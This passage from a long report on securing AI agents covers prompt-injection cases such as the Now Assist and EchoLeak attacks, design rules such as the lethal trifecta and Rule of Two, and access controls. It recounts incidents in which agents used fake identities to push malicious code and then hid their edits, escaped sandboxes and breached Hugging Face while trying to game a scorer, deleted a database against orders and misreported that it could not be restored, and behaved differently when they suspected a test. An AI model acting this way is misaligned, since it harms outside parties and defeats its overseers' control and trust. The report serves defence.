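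The access rules on the tickets also worked as designed. They kept the low-privileged user out of the restricted ticket but let the agents in because Now Assist agents normally run with the privileges of the person who started the interaction, in this case an administrator. Running an agent with its user's privileges protects the company from that user, but not from the writer of a ticket that the user asks the agent to read.

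ServiceNow replied that the system was working as intended and revised its documentation to explain the risks more clearly. Costello also called it "expected behavior" and blamed the default options. They agree on the facts but differ on how alarming they are. Because ServiceNow did not consider the behaviour a defect, customers had no patch to install and had to check their own settings.

ServiceNow treated a second discovery by Costello differently. That flaw, BodySnatcher, allowed account takeover through a faulty integration (Willing, 2026, *AppOmni Uncovers Agentic AI Security Vulnerability in ServiceNow's API and Agents*). It received an entry in the public vulnerability databases, and ServiceNow released corrected versions. GCVE's *CVE-2025-12420* lists it under "Execution with Unnecessary Privileges". Security teams can track such entries automatically, but they may never see a change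 to a documentation page.

AppOmni mainly recommends requiring a person's approval before an agent uses any tool that changes records or sends email, since the attacks worked only where tools could run without approval. It also advises companies to leave off a setting that overrides such approvals, and to divide agents into teams that each do one job. A deceived agent could then enlist only the few others on its team, which limits the damage but does not prevent the deception. AppOmni also suggests continuous monitoring, which it sells. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue hosted at MIT, classifies Costello's findings as research into a risk, not an incident.

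### Why harmless permissions become harmful together

Each permission held by the two Now Assist agents looked reasonable, since a ticket sorter has to read tickets and a record editor has to edit records. The danger came from combining these permissions, and the number of possible combinations grows faster than the number of permissions.

If an agent can read from 6 sources and send information out through 4 channels, information could leave by 6 × 4 = 24 routes, because any source can be paired with any channel. If the company adds a fifth channel, such as a form on a supplier's website, the agent gains 6 routes, one for each source, for a total of 30. In general, *r* sources and *s* channels give *r* × *s* routes, so each new channel adds *r* routes and each new source adds *s*.

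A company that approves permissions one at a time makes ten decisions about the original agent and may never consider any of the 24 routes. Whoever approves the supplier's form will ask whether the agent should fill in forms, but may not know that it can also read the payroll folder, which a colleague approved in the spring.

Most routes are harmless. If only two of the six sources hold confidential information, 8 of the 24 routes need attention. But channels are easy to overlook. In Costello's first test, the information left through a ticket's description field, which few people would have listed as a means of communication. Some dangerous combinations don't involve sending data at all. OpenAI's guide gives the example of combining unrestricted internet access with a shell, which lets an agent run arbitrary commands. An agent with both can get around the limits built into its other tools,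 so OpenAI recommends testing permissions in combination as well as separately.

### The lethal trifecta

Since nobody can examine every combination, some researchers have proposed simple rules for avoiding the most dangerous ones. The best known is in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, where Willison (2025) warns against giving an agent three things at once: access to private data, exposure to content that an attacker could have written, and a way to communicate externally. An attacker can trick an agent that has all three into sending them the private data.

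These are three of the four conditions behind EchoLeak, the flaw in Microsoft's Copilot. The fourth was that the model followed instructions in the text it retrieved. Willison assumes that models will do this, so he is suspicious of products that claim to catch 95% of injection attacks, a rate he calls a failing grade in web security.

The route-counting example shows why Willison wants to remove one of the three completely. If outsiders can write to 2 of an agent's 6 sources and the agent has 4 channels, an attacker can choose among 2 × 6 × 4 = 48 combinations of a place to plant text, a source to read and a channel to send through. Closing half of the channels still leaves 24, but closing all of them or removing every source that outsiders can write to leaves none.

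Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers demonstrated such thefts, and notes that the vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the path by which data left. Users who combine tools themselves don't have this protection. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting tools to models, makes it easy to combine one supplier's mail reader with another's web browser, though neither supplier knows the other's tool is in use. A single connector can also be enough for a theft. GitHub's official MCP server, for example, could read public comments written by anyone, open private code and publish changes where outsiders could see them.

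### The Rule of Two and its critics

Willison's rule is about stolen data. It does not cover an agent that a planted message persuades to delete files or make a payment. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the trifecta and widens it to include such actions. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta recommends that within one session an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

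- it processes untrustworthy inputs;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change the state of a system or communicate externally.

A session lasts until the agent starts again with an empty prompt. If a task needs all three properties in one session, the agent should not work autonomously, and a person or some other reliable check has to approve its actions. Meta gives three hypothetical designs, each restricting a different property.

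| Agent | Property restricted | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| Travel assistant | Changing state or communicating | The user confirms every booking or payment, and the agent opens only web addresses supplied by trusted sources |
| Web research assistant | Sensitive systems and private data | The browser runs in a sandbox without the user's logged-in sessions |
| Internal coding agent | Untrustworthy inputs | A filter admits only data from approved authors |

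An agent's combination of capabilities can also change partway through a session. For example, it might research a question on the open web, then lose its ability to communicate externally before it opens internal documents. Text planted on a web page could still influence the agent, but it could no longer send anything out.

In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) objected that Meta's diagram of the rule marked every pair of properties as safe. An agent that reads untrustworthy text and can change things may do harm even without private data. For example, an agent that reads visitors' comments and updates a company's public website could publish whatever a visitor had planted. Willison added that making an exception for this pair would spoil the rule's simplicity. Meta accepted the criticism and relabelled the diagram. Meta presents the rule as protection against the most severe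 results of prompt injection and as a supplement to least privilege. Least privilege would limit what the website agent could edit.

Human approval is another weak point. Evoke Security (2025), a vendor, argues that it shifts the burden to users, who are known to handle it badly. Meta concedes that a user may confirm a warning without reading it, and that approval works poorly for background tasks because nobody is there to give it. The office agent reads customers' emails, looks up their accounts and issues refunds, so it has all three properties, and the rule would permit it only with supervision. An employee who has to approve 200 refunds a day may give the later ones little thought.

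The Now Assist case also shows that it can be hard to decide what counts as one agent. The sorting agent read untrustworthy text and had an administrator's access to data. Someone who assessed it alone might have concluded that it had only two of the three properties, but it could get the third by having the record-editing agent change records. The rule therefore has to apply to an agent together with everything it can enlist. The planted text came from an account inside the company, so a designer who distrusted only outsiders would have missed it.

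Neither rule would have prevented the Drift thefts, because the attacker used the tokens directly. The rules also don't address an agent's own mistakes, as Meta acknowledges. The invoice agent can renew a subscription without permission even if it has read nothing written by an attacker.

### Reach, blast radius and completed effect

The Rule of Two sorts agents into those that need supervision and those that don't, but it does not distinguish an agent that can refund $20 from one that can refund $20,000. OpenAI's guide offers three measures for comparing agents by the harm they could do.

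An agent's *reachable surface* is the data and systems it can access, the actions it can take and the destinations it can reach. The *effective blast radius* is the harm still possible after the organisation enforces its security controls. The *maximum completed effect* is the most serious thing the agent can finish doing before a person or a separate control has to decide whether it may go further.

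OpenAI applies the measures to an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. Its reachable surface is broad because it can read sensitive records and prepare messages to outsiders. Requiring approval before it sends a message reduces the blast radius, but by then the agent has already read the records and may be able to disclose them by another permitted route. OpenAI therefore advises limiting what the agent can read as well as what it can send. It also singles out effects that are hard to reverse, such as disclosure, even though reading a record changes nothing in the system.

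The maximum completed effect is easy to underestimate when a limit applies to each action but not to the total. Suppose the office agent may issue refunds of up to $100 each without approval. If nothing limits the number of refunds, a deceived agent could issue 300 refunds of $100 overnight, and the company would lose $30,000 without anyone approving them. A daily cap of $1,000 would reduce the overnight loss to $1,000. To enforce the cap, the payment service has to keep a running total of the agent's refunds each day.

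## When agents exceed their task without an attacker

An agent can take unauthorised actions even if nobody has deceived it or stolen its credentials. The invoice agent that renews a subscription uses a payment tool its company gave it, whereas other agents have got past controls that their operators set up to stop them. A company that confuses these two failures will probably fix the wrong thing.

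Suppose an employee asks the office agent to find a missing invoice, and the agent finds it in the finance director's mailbox. If the company let the agent open every mailbox, the agent had excess reach, meaning its permissions covered more than its task. Every system worked as configured, so there is no flaw to repair. The company should remove the permission the task didn't need, or at least tell the agent which mailboxes are off limits.

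If the company had restricted the agent to the billing mailbox and it got into the director's anyway, the agent broke a boundary. Its permissions were already narrow, so narrowing them further would achieve little. The company has to find and fix the flaw, revoke any credentials the agent picked up, and add a second barrier behind the one that failed.

One incident can involve both failures, because an operator may allow an agent to use the internet and the agent may then use that access to break into someone else's system.

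### Internet access granted on purpose

In July 2026, agents exceeded their task during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes an exercise on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent has to solve a security challenge, such as retrieving protected data. AISI tested seven models in 122 runs. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations.

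In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It created several false identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

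AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, partly so that they could download tools and partly because a human attacker would have it. It had also switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure everything the models could do. A sandbox separated the agents from AISI's other systems, and none of them tried to leave it. However, some of what the agents did with the internet access AISI had allowed violated the terms of service of GitHub, which hosted the project.

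AISI gives several reasons for the behaviour. The task was hard, and in some runs AISI had misconfigured the prompt, which led the agent to conclude wrongly that it had to exceed the task's scope to solve the challenge. But agents also overstepped in runs where they had the instructions they needed. AISI had not told them to avoid approaching real people, as it thought models trained to behave well would not need that instruction. It had also accepted the risk of open internet access for earlier models and did not reassess that risk quickly enough as models improved.

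Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that these occurred in nine of the model's 43 runs, or about 21%. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two actions in one of its 35 runs, and the remaining five models took none in their 44 runs. The 21% is a poor guide to how often Mythos 5 would take such actions in other settings. One agent took most of the 19 actions in a sustained effort, and later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left online, so the runs were not independent. UK AISI cautions that it saw a small number of events under very specific conditions and cannot say how likely they are in other settings. It could not establish when the agents understood that they were acting in the real world.

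The unsanctioned activity took place between 25 and 28 July, so some of it went unnoticed for up to three days. AISI discovered it when general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert, but AISI had no monitoring of the evaluation itself as it ran. Its fixes address excessive access rather than a broken sandbox. AISI is adding monitoring of evaluations as they run, finer network controls, and checks that each task can be solved by the intended route. Staff must also justify internet access for each evaluation instead of granting it by default.

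### Access that nobody meant to grant

An operator can also give an agent more access than intended by accident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. OpenAI had a similar case with its testing partner Irregular. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), models that had internet access by mistake broke into a real website with the same name as a fictional company in the test.

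In these cases the agents broke through boundaries belonging to people outside the test. The tester had mistakenly described the environment as closed when it was open. Telling the agents to stay inside the simulation would not have helped much, because their instructions already placed every target inside it. The tester has to check whether the environment is connected to outside systems.

Anthropic found three of the four cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have reached the internet. That search missed a set of transcripts in which a model also had access, and the fourth case, from January 2026, was not discovered until August. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else of similar severity. Few companies keep records on that scale or could afford to search them, so an agent's accidental access may go undiscovered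 for much longer elsewhere.

### A deleted database

Agents with more access than their task requires also cause trouble in everyday work, outside tests where safeguards are deliberately switched off. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. By Lemkin's public account, the agent deleted the application's live database after he had told it to make no more changes, then wrongly reported that the data could not be restored.

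The agent's access allowed it to delete the database without bypassing anything, and Lemkin's order to stop existed only as text in its prompt. Unlike AISI's agents, which had no explicit instruction to leave real people alone, Lemkin's agent had an instruction that covered what it was about to do, and the instruction did not stop it. Stating a task's limits makes overstepping less likely and easier to recognise, but the agent can still overstep.

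Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that Replit would automatically keep development databases separate from live ones. An agent working on a development copy could still misread its instructions, but it could destroy only that copy, which the developer can replace.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during tests in which they were supposed to work separately and offline. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents were taking ExploitGym, which tests whether models can find and exploit flaws in software. They got past the controls that isolated them and exchanged messages through an internal service. An internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release was the main driver, although GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

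Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports, based on OpenAI's technical account, that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also entered a customer's environment at the cloud company Modal Labs and a user's account at a service OpenAI did not name. Inside OpenAI, they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials from the company's security monitoring tool. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data or its products.

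OpenAI had warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the improvised message board and other agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents using the board to move through the network. The on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage. OpenAI's security team rebuilt the affected service, which erased the board, and the evaluations resumed. Those leading the repair did not know what the board was for, and the agents made another within days.

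The intrusion into Hugging Face peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a worried customer. On 19 July, an internal alert led OpenAI to trace the intrusion to its own agents. OpenAI's staff had seen a boundary failing about seven weeks before they understood the consequences. The people who received the earlier signals treated them as a problem for one team or one server. A better detector would not have changed the decision of 27 June.

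### Why the agents kept going

Part of the explanation is that many of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%), and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also let some agents reason far more than its public products allow, and agents that reasoned more sometimes turned to riskier strategies.

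The research organisations METR and Redwood Research, which investigated at OpenAI's request, counted about 1,200 agents on the board, of which some 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The two organisations told Forlini that the agents could already produce an answer for any task but did not know how to get the automated scorer to accept their answers as legitimately found. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI adds that its version of the scorer never made the check the agents were trying to pass, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

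Researchers call this kind of behaviour reward hacking, in which a model earns credit for a task by a method its trainers didn't intend. OpenAI found that agents increasingly probed the limits of their environment during a training run that contributed to the research model. Some received rewards after doing so, which would have reinforced the probing.

Some agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote in its reasoning that it had been asked to exploit a test target, not an outside company, and paused. Another agent, which had no authority to approve the attack, then posted a go-ahead on the board, and the hesitant agent treated it as authorisation. Other agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. A stated scope can therefore influence an agent, but a peer's message can still override it, much as planted text can override a legitimate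 instruction.

OpenAI made its changes because a boundary had failed. It is isolating test workloads more strictly from one another and from the internet, so that a single compromised service no longer gives access to both. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, it now requires automated monitoring of the written reasoning in all training and evaluations that involve tools. Staff who receive the most severe alerts must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI also paused some training, and it is teaching models to stop or ask for help when a task looks broken. Teaching them this would also help prevent overreach, since AISI's agents overstepped partly because their task seemed to have no permitted solution.

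### The Medicare portal

Unlike both of those incidents, the Australian case did not begin with a task that called for hacking. In *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, Coker (2026) reports that OpenAI's research team had asked an agent to look into public spending on medicines. The agent gained unauthorised access to a government portal for Medicare statistics and retrieved both public and non-public files. Investigators had found no evidence that it accessed personal information or that the breach extended to the wider network.

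Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the timeline from documents released in parliament. The breach took place on 19 June, after the agent had failed to get non-public data from a different Australian agency. OpenAI found the breach in a retrospective review of billions of runs and had recorded it by 12 August. On 10 September, 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after learning of it, OpenAI emailed an address for tips from the public at Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal. The agency's staff read the email the following afternoon. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, who announced the breach on 24 September, criticised both the delay and the way OpenAI had reported it.

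The agent needed the internet for its research, and the portal was a sensible place to look for spending figures. OpenAI could not have prevented the breach by removing permissions the task didn't need, and a list of approved websites might well have included the portal. Services Australia had to repair the boundary that failed, which was its own, but only OpenAI could have seen from the beginning what its agent was doing. Remedying such a breach takes both the agent's operator and the owner of the system it breaks into, and in this case they did not speak for almost twelve weeks.

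### A lower rate of sandbox violations

Anthropic has measured how often its models exceed their limits in a deliberately weakened sandbox. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, November 2026) reports that Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. The rate fell to about a twelfth of its earlier level, and nearly all of that fall had come by Opus 5.5. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) also reports the improvement.

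The figures are harder to interpret because models can sometimes tell when they are being tested. Anthropic examines models' internal activity for signs that they treat a situation as a test and let this affect what they do. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites Anthropic's automated behavioural audits, which found signs that this shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema criticises Anthropic for giving almost no estimate of how much this changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

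A simple calculation shows why the size of the effect matters. Suppose that a model recognises a share *a* of the tests and never leaves the sandbox when it does. If it leaves in a share *u* of the tests it fails to recognise, the measured rate is

*r* = (1 − *a*) × *u*, so *u* = *r* / (1 − *a*).

With *r* = 3.1% and *a* = 43%, the rate in unrecognised tests, *u*, would be 5.4%, still far below 39%. But *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) describes an AISI test in which a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. With *a* = 96%, *u* would be 78%, and the apparent improvement would disappear.

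The second result is not a realistic estimate. Considering that something might be a test is much weaker than concluding that it is one, and neither percentage comes from the sandbox scenarios. It is also extreme to assume that a model behaves perfectly whenever it suspects a test. The calculation does show that very different models could produce the same 3.1%, depending on a quantity that nobody has measured well. The comparison with Opus 5.5 is somewhat reassuring, because the measured rate hardly changed while signs of test awareness became more common.

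A model can also behave worse when it suspects that it is in a simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) rebuilt AISI's evaluation as a simulation and reran the model in it. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation, and gave invalid justifications for this. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other providers. A model that believes its victims are imaginary may do things in a test that it would not do elsewhere, but the original incident shows that it can hold this belief about real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators not to dismiss bad behaviour on the grounds that the model thought it was in a simulation.

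According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree over whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they detect that they are being tested. In its September *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had already raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the incidents in security evaluations.

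### From tests to ordinary deployments

The incidents at AISI and OpenAI are weak evidence of how an office agent would behave. The testers had removed filters that customers normally get and had set the agents to attack software, so the forbidden actions were similar to the assigned ones. Some of the tasks may also have had no solution. After its incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym. OpenAI found that the rate of compromise can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's production harness and system prompt (the standing instructions that OpenAI gives it).

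That is the best available evidence that ordinary deployments are safer, though OpenAI measured it on its own models and on a single type of task. Even after a hundredfold reduction, the number of incidents depends on the number of runs. If an unprotected model overstepped seriously in one run in 50, the protected one would do so in one in 5,000. A business with 50,000 comparable runs a month would still expect about ten such events.

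Deployments also differ in how well they are protected. The Medicare agent was doing ordinary research, but as an internal agent it lacked the usual safeguards of public models. A company that builds its own harness gets only the safeguards the developer applies to the model itself, plus any the company adds. Openly released models can come with even fewer, and OpenAI expects some of them to reach comparable capabilities soon. In milder cases, the agents that Zhang and colleagues put under pressure often overstepped on everyday tasks unrelated to hacking.

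Evaluations without safeguards are therefore more useful for deciding what an agent must not be able to reach than for estimating how often it will try. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) draws a similar lesson for AISI's own work, that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected. To estimate frequency, a company would have to test its agent as deployed, with the same harness, instructions and permissions. OpenAI's hundredfold difference came from changing what surrounded the model, so a rate measured on the model alone could be off by a factor of a hundred or more.

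## What access control and network boundaries can stop

Access control and network boundaries let a company decide which of its agent's requests succeed, even though it cannot reliably predict whether the agent will follow a planted instruction or go beyond its task. Another system has to accept each request before it takes effect, and these controls apply at that point, regardless of what led the agent to make the request.

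### A refund in a well-built system

Suppose an employee again asks the office agent to check account 4417 for a duplicate charge and refund it. In a well-built system, the agent has its own identity, separate from the employee's. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft by engineers at companies including OpenAI, AWS and Okta, treats an agent as a workload, meaning a running program that must identify itself to other programs. When the agent starts, a provisioning service checks evidence such as which software is running and where, then issues a short-lived credential. Stronger credentials work only with a secret cryptographic key, so a thief who copies the credential alone cannot use it. The draft advises against fixed API keys, which work for anyone who holds them, usually last a long time and are hard to replace.

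This credential shows which program is making a request, but not what task the program should be doing. For that, OpenAI recommends a task token, which the system creates when the employee makes the request. The token is tied to the employee and to the running copy of the agent, and it can record the task's purpose and limits. When the agent needs the billing mailbox, its harness exchanges the task token for a narrower, short-lived credential that works only there. The harness makes further exchanges for the October charges and for the refund. The authorisation server, which issues the tokens, can refuse any of these exchanges before the agent contacts the system involved.

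The access token sent to the payment service has one field for the agent and another for the person it serves, and Kasselman and colleagues require the service to consider both. This check stops the trainee who asked the agent for a customer's bank details from getting them. The agent may be allowed to work on every account, but the trainee is not, so the database rejects the request.

The payment service confirms that the token is genuine, unexpired and meant for this service, and that it permits an $80 refund to account 4417. If the service consists of several smaller programs, it can swap the access token for a transaction token, which is valid for one operation with fixed details. An intruder who stole the transaction token inside the service could not use it to turn an $80 refund into an $800 one.

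Finally, the agent's server can connect only to the model provider, the authorisation server and the three systems the agent works with. If a planted email deceives the agent, these controls handle the agent's requests as follows.

| Request from the deceived agent | Result |
|---|---|
| Open the finance director's mailbox | The mail server refuses, because the token covers only the billing mailbox |
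| Refund a different account | The payment service refuses, because the token covers only account 4417 |
| Refund $800 to account 4417 | The payment service refuses, because the limit is $80 |
| Upload the customer list to a file-sharing site | The network boundary blocks the connection |
| Email account 4417's details to a stranger | The mail server sends the message, unless it restricts recipients |

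The last request succeeds because writing to the customer is part of the job. The company could block it by having the mail server accept only the address on file for account 4417.

The $80 limit is harder to set than the table suggests, because the employee named the account but did not know the amount. If the model supplies the figure, a deceived model can supply $800 and receive a token for it. The limit has to come from a source the model cannot influence, such as the payment service's record of the October charges. Kasselman and colleagues expect the agent's "mission", usually a request in ordinary language, to be turned into specific permissions before the agent asks for access, but their draft does not cover how. A system can therefore follow the draft fully and still issue a valid token for the wrong action.

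### Why a system prompt enforces nothing

A simpler design gives the agent one broad credential and puts the limits in the system prompt, for instance by telling the agent to show users only the records they are cleared to see. The prompt influences what the model writes, but nothing checks the model's requests against it. The database receives only the query and the credential. If a user or a planted message gets the model to ignore the rule, the query still succeeds because the credential allows it.

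Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* describes an alternative from Gee Rittenhouse of AWS and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. They would use the company's existing access system to apply the user's permissions when the agent retrieves data, and filter the results before they reach the model. Their rule of thumb is that if a person cannot open a record through the normal application, an agent acting for that person should not be able to either.

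Suppose the database holds 10,000 accounts and the trainee may see 200 of them. With the prompt-based design, the other 9,800 stay private only if the model follows its instructions. With Rittenhouse and Johnson's design, the query can return at most 200 accounts, so the model never receives the rest and no prompt can extract them from it.

A filter based on the user's permissions would not have stopped the Now Assist attack, because that user was an administrator. The agent should therefore get only what both the user's permissions and the task allow. If the trainee may see 200 accounts and the task concerns one of them, the query should return only that account.

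Even with correct filtering, an agent can combine records from several sources into an answer that is more sensitive than any of them. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) raise this problem in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper for NIST. They ask how a company should decide whether the user may see the combined answer, but do not offer a solution.

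Rittenhouse and Johnson also want a policy engine to examine every tool call and refuse any that no rule allows. The engine can sit in the harness or in a gateway between the agent and its tools. Both are outside the model, so planted text cannot override the engine, but it checks only the requests that pass through it. An agent that can run shell commands may reach the database another way, and the thieves who stole Drift's tokens never went through the chatbot. A check in the database itself covers every route to it, including unforeseen ones.

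OpenAI advises companies to place each control as close as possible to the effect it limits. The payment service should enforce payment limits, and the code repository should block unsafe changes. A gateway is still useful in front of an older system whose permissions are too coarse to let an agent correct a customer's address without also letting it delete the customer's record.

Human approval also has to reach the system that carries out the action. If an employee clicks "Allow" in the agent's own window, the payment service must rely on the agent's software to report the click accurately. Kasselman and colleagues do not count such a click as authorisation. They want the authorisation server to confirm the action with the employee directly, perhaps through a phone notification, and then issue a token for it. They concede that the protocol they suggest was not designed for approvals in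 the middle of a task and may need more work.

### Sandboxes and outbound limits

Credentials determine what other systems will accept from an agent, but they do not restrict what it does on the machine where it runs. A sandbox restricts the agent there by limiting the files, processes and network connections it can use. The harness may not provide this isolation, although companies sometimes assume it does. OpenAI warns that isolation depends on the environment in which the harness runs.

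In OpenAI's example, a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug in a private repository. The repository contains instructions for the agent to install an unapproved package and switch off a security test. Package and repository rules block both changes, and the agent's permissions let it propose a fix but not merge one. Limits on outbound network traffic help contain anything the agent tries to send. The agent may still waste time or propose a harmful change, but the change does not reach the live product.

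A list of approved destinations limits which sites an agent can reach, but not what it does there. If the list includes a code-hosting site so that the agent can download libraries, the agent may also be able to open an account there and post. To allow downloads but block posting, the company needs a proxy that distinguishes downloads from uploads, or a site whose own permissions do so.

An agent can also leak data by reading a web page, because the page's address can contain information that the page's owner will see. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an association of AI developers, describes a defence in which agents do not automatically open addresses that are missing from public indexes. An address made up to carry one company's secrets will not be in an index. Some developers also offer a "logged out" mode, in which the agent browses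 without the user's credentials, so it has less private data to leak.

### The earlier cases

The table applies these controls to cases from earlier sections. It gives the most direct control that would have prevented the main harm.

| Case | Control | Would it have been enough? |
|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Closed network route | Yes. Copilot could not have sent the data out |
| Insider who had the update agent delete firewall logs | Per-request check | Yes. The insider lacked permission to delete them |
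| Now Assist's copied ticket | Narrower credential | Yes. A token for one ticket would not open another |
| Replit's deleted database | Narrower credential | Yes. Access to a development copy would not reach the live data |
| Drift thefts | Per-request check | Probably, if it covered where each request came from |
| Unapproved subscription renewal | Per-request check | Only if the payment service required a purchase order |
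| AISI's test | Closed network route | Yes, but the test would have been less realistic |
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | Closed network route | No. The agents got past the one that existed |
| Medicare portal | Closed network route | Only if the list had left out a plausible source |

Short-lived credentials would have helped less in the Drift case than one might expect, because many systems also issue a refresh token, which a program uses to obtain new access tokens when the old ones expire. A thief who takes both tokens, or who controls the server that renews them, can maintain access. Checking where each request came from would have been more useful, because Drift's real traffic came from known addresses.

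The company can block the renewal by setting the payment service to accept only payments that match an approved purchase order, because the renewal has none. This works as long as the agent cannot create purchase orders itself.

The last two incidents in the table are less encouraging. In one, OpenAI needed a second, independent barrier behind the one its test agents got past. Narrower credentials would also have made the 956 secrets the agents read along the way less useful. In the other, the Medicare case, OpenAI's own access controls could do little to protect an outside system that its agent had reason to visit.

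These controls are harder to set up correctly than they seem in hindsight. In the security tests that Anthropic reviewed, the operators believed they had closed the network route, but it was still open. If no one has tested a boundary, it may not be in place even though the documentation describes it.

### Standards and drafts

Most parts of the refund system already exist, but the documents that adapt them to agents are at different stages. NIST published the final version of its zero-trust architecture in 2020. It is guidance for organisations, not a technical standard that products must meet, and its principle that every resource should check every request applies to agents without changes.

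How to apply the rest of it is less settled. The concept paper by Booth and colleagues, a draft from February 2026, seeks public comment on how zero trust should work for agents and how to set least privilege for software whose actions are hard to predict at deployment. It also proposes a project to build a working example, which would at first cover only agents inside an enterprise, not unknown agents from outside.

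NIST staff have since written posts on agent identity, including Fisher's *Back to the Future* (2026) in August and Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026) in October. In September, NIST (2026) also finalised guidelines on keeping attackers from obtaining identity and access tokens. The guidelines cover tokens in general, so they help protect agents too.

Developers already use the published specification for MCP, the common standard for connecting tools to models. Model Context Protocol (2026) reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits when it released the current version in July. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out the access rules, but supporting them is optional, and they cover only connections over the web. A tool that runs on the user's own computer and communicates directly with the agent takes its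 credentials from its environment instead. The rules build on OAuth 2.1, which is a draft, although its predecessor, OAuth 2.0, has been widely used for years.

A tool server that follows the rules rejects any token that was not issued for it and does not pass the tokens it receives on to other services. *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) explains why with the example of an assistant that fetches a document from a company's file store. Without the first rule, a malicious server could take the token the assistant gave it and use it at another server that trusts the same issuer. Without the second, the file store might forward the assistant's token to its own storage supplier, and each extra holder would be another place to steal it. The file store must instead obtain a separate token for the supplier.

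The July version also puts the name of the requested tool in a header, the part of a message that a gateway can read without opening the rest. A gateway can use this to block the refund tool for agents that shouldn't issue refunds. It cannot use the header to distinguish an $80 refund from an $800 one, because the amount is in the body of the message. The Frontier Model Forum notes that the security of controls like these depends on how carefully people implement them as well as on the protocol.

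The work of Kasselman and colleagues is at an earlier stage. It began as an individual proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that develops most internet standards. By September 2026 an IETF working group had adopted it and replaced it with a draft of its own. Adoption means the group has agreed to work on the text, which may still change a great deal. *Workload Authorization Grant* (2026), by Carleton of Anthropic, extends the framework to platforms that host many agents for each customer. It is also only a draft. A company can build the refund system today from existing parts, but there is no finished standard for agents that it can use to check a supplier's product.

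### Broad jobs and narrow permissions

Least privilege is easy to apply to an agent that does one thing, but an agent that handles "anything to do with billing" will eventually need most of the billing department's permissions.

An operator can grant permissions when the agent needs them instead of at the start. Under MCP, a server that refuses a request can name the missing permission, and the agent's software can then ask for a token that includes it. Suppose a purchasing agent amends a contract in one job out of a hundred. If it gets that permission only on demand, an attacker who deceives it during the other 99 jobs has to make it request the permission first, and the authorisation server can refuse the request or refer it to a person.

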